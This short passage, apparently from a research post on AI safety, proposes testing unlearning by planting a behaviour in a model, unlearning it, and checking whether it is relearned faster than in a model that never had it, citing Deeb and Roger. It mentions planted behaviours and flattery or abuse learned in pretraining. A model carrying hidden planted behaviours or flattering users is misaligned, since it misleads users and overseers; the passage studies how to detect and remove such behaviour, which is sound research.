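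The same set-up could test unlearning directly. Researchers could plant a behaviour, unlearn it, and then train both the unlearned model and the original model, which never had the behaviour, on a few examples of it. If the unlearned model picked up the behaviour no faster than the original, that would be good evidence of removal. If Deeb and Roger's warning about fine-tuned facts also holds for behaviours, the result would be weaker evidence about abuse or flattery learned in pretraining.
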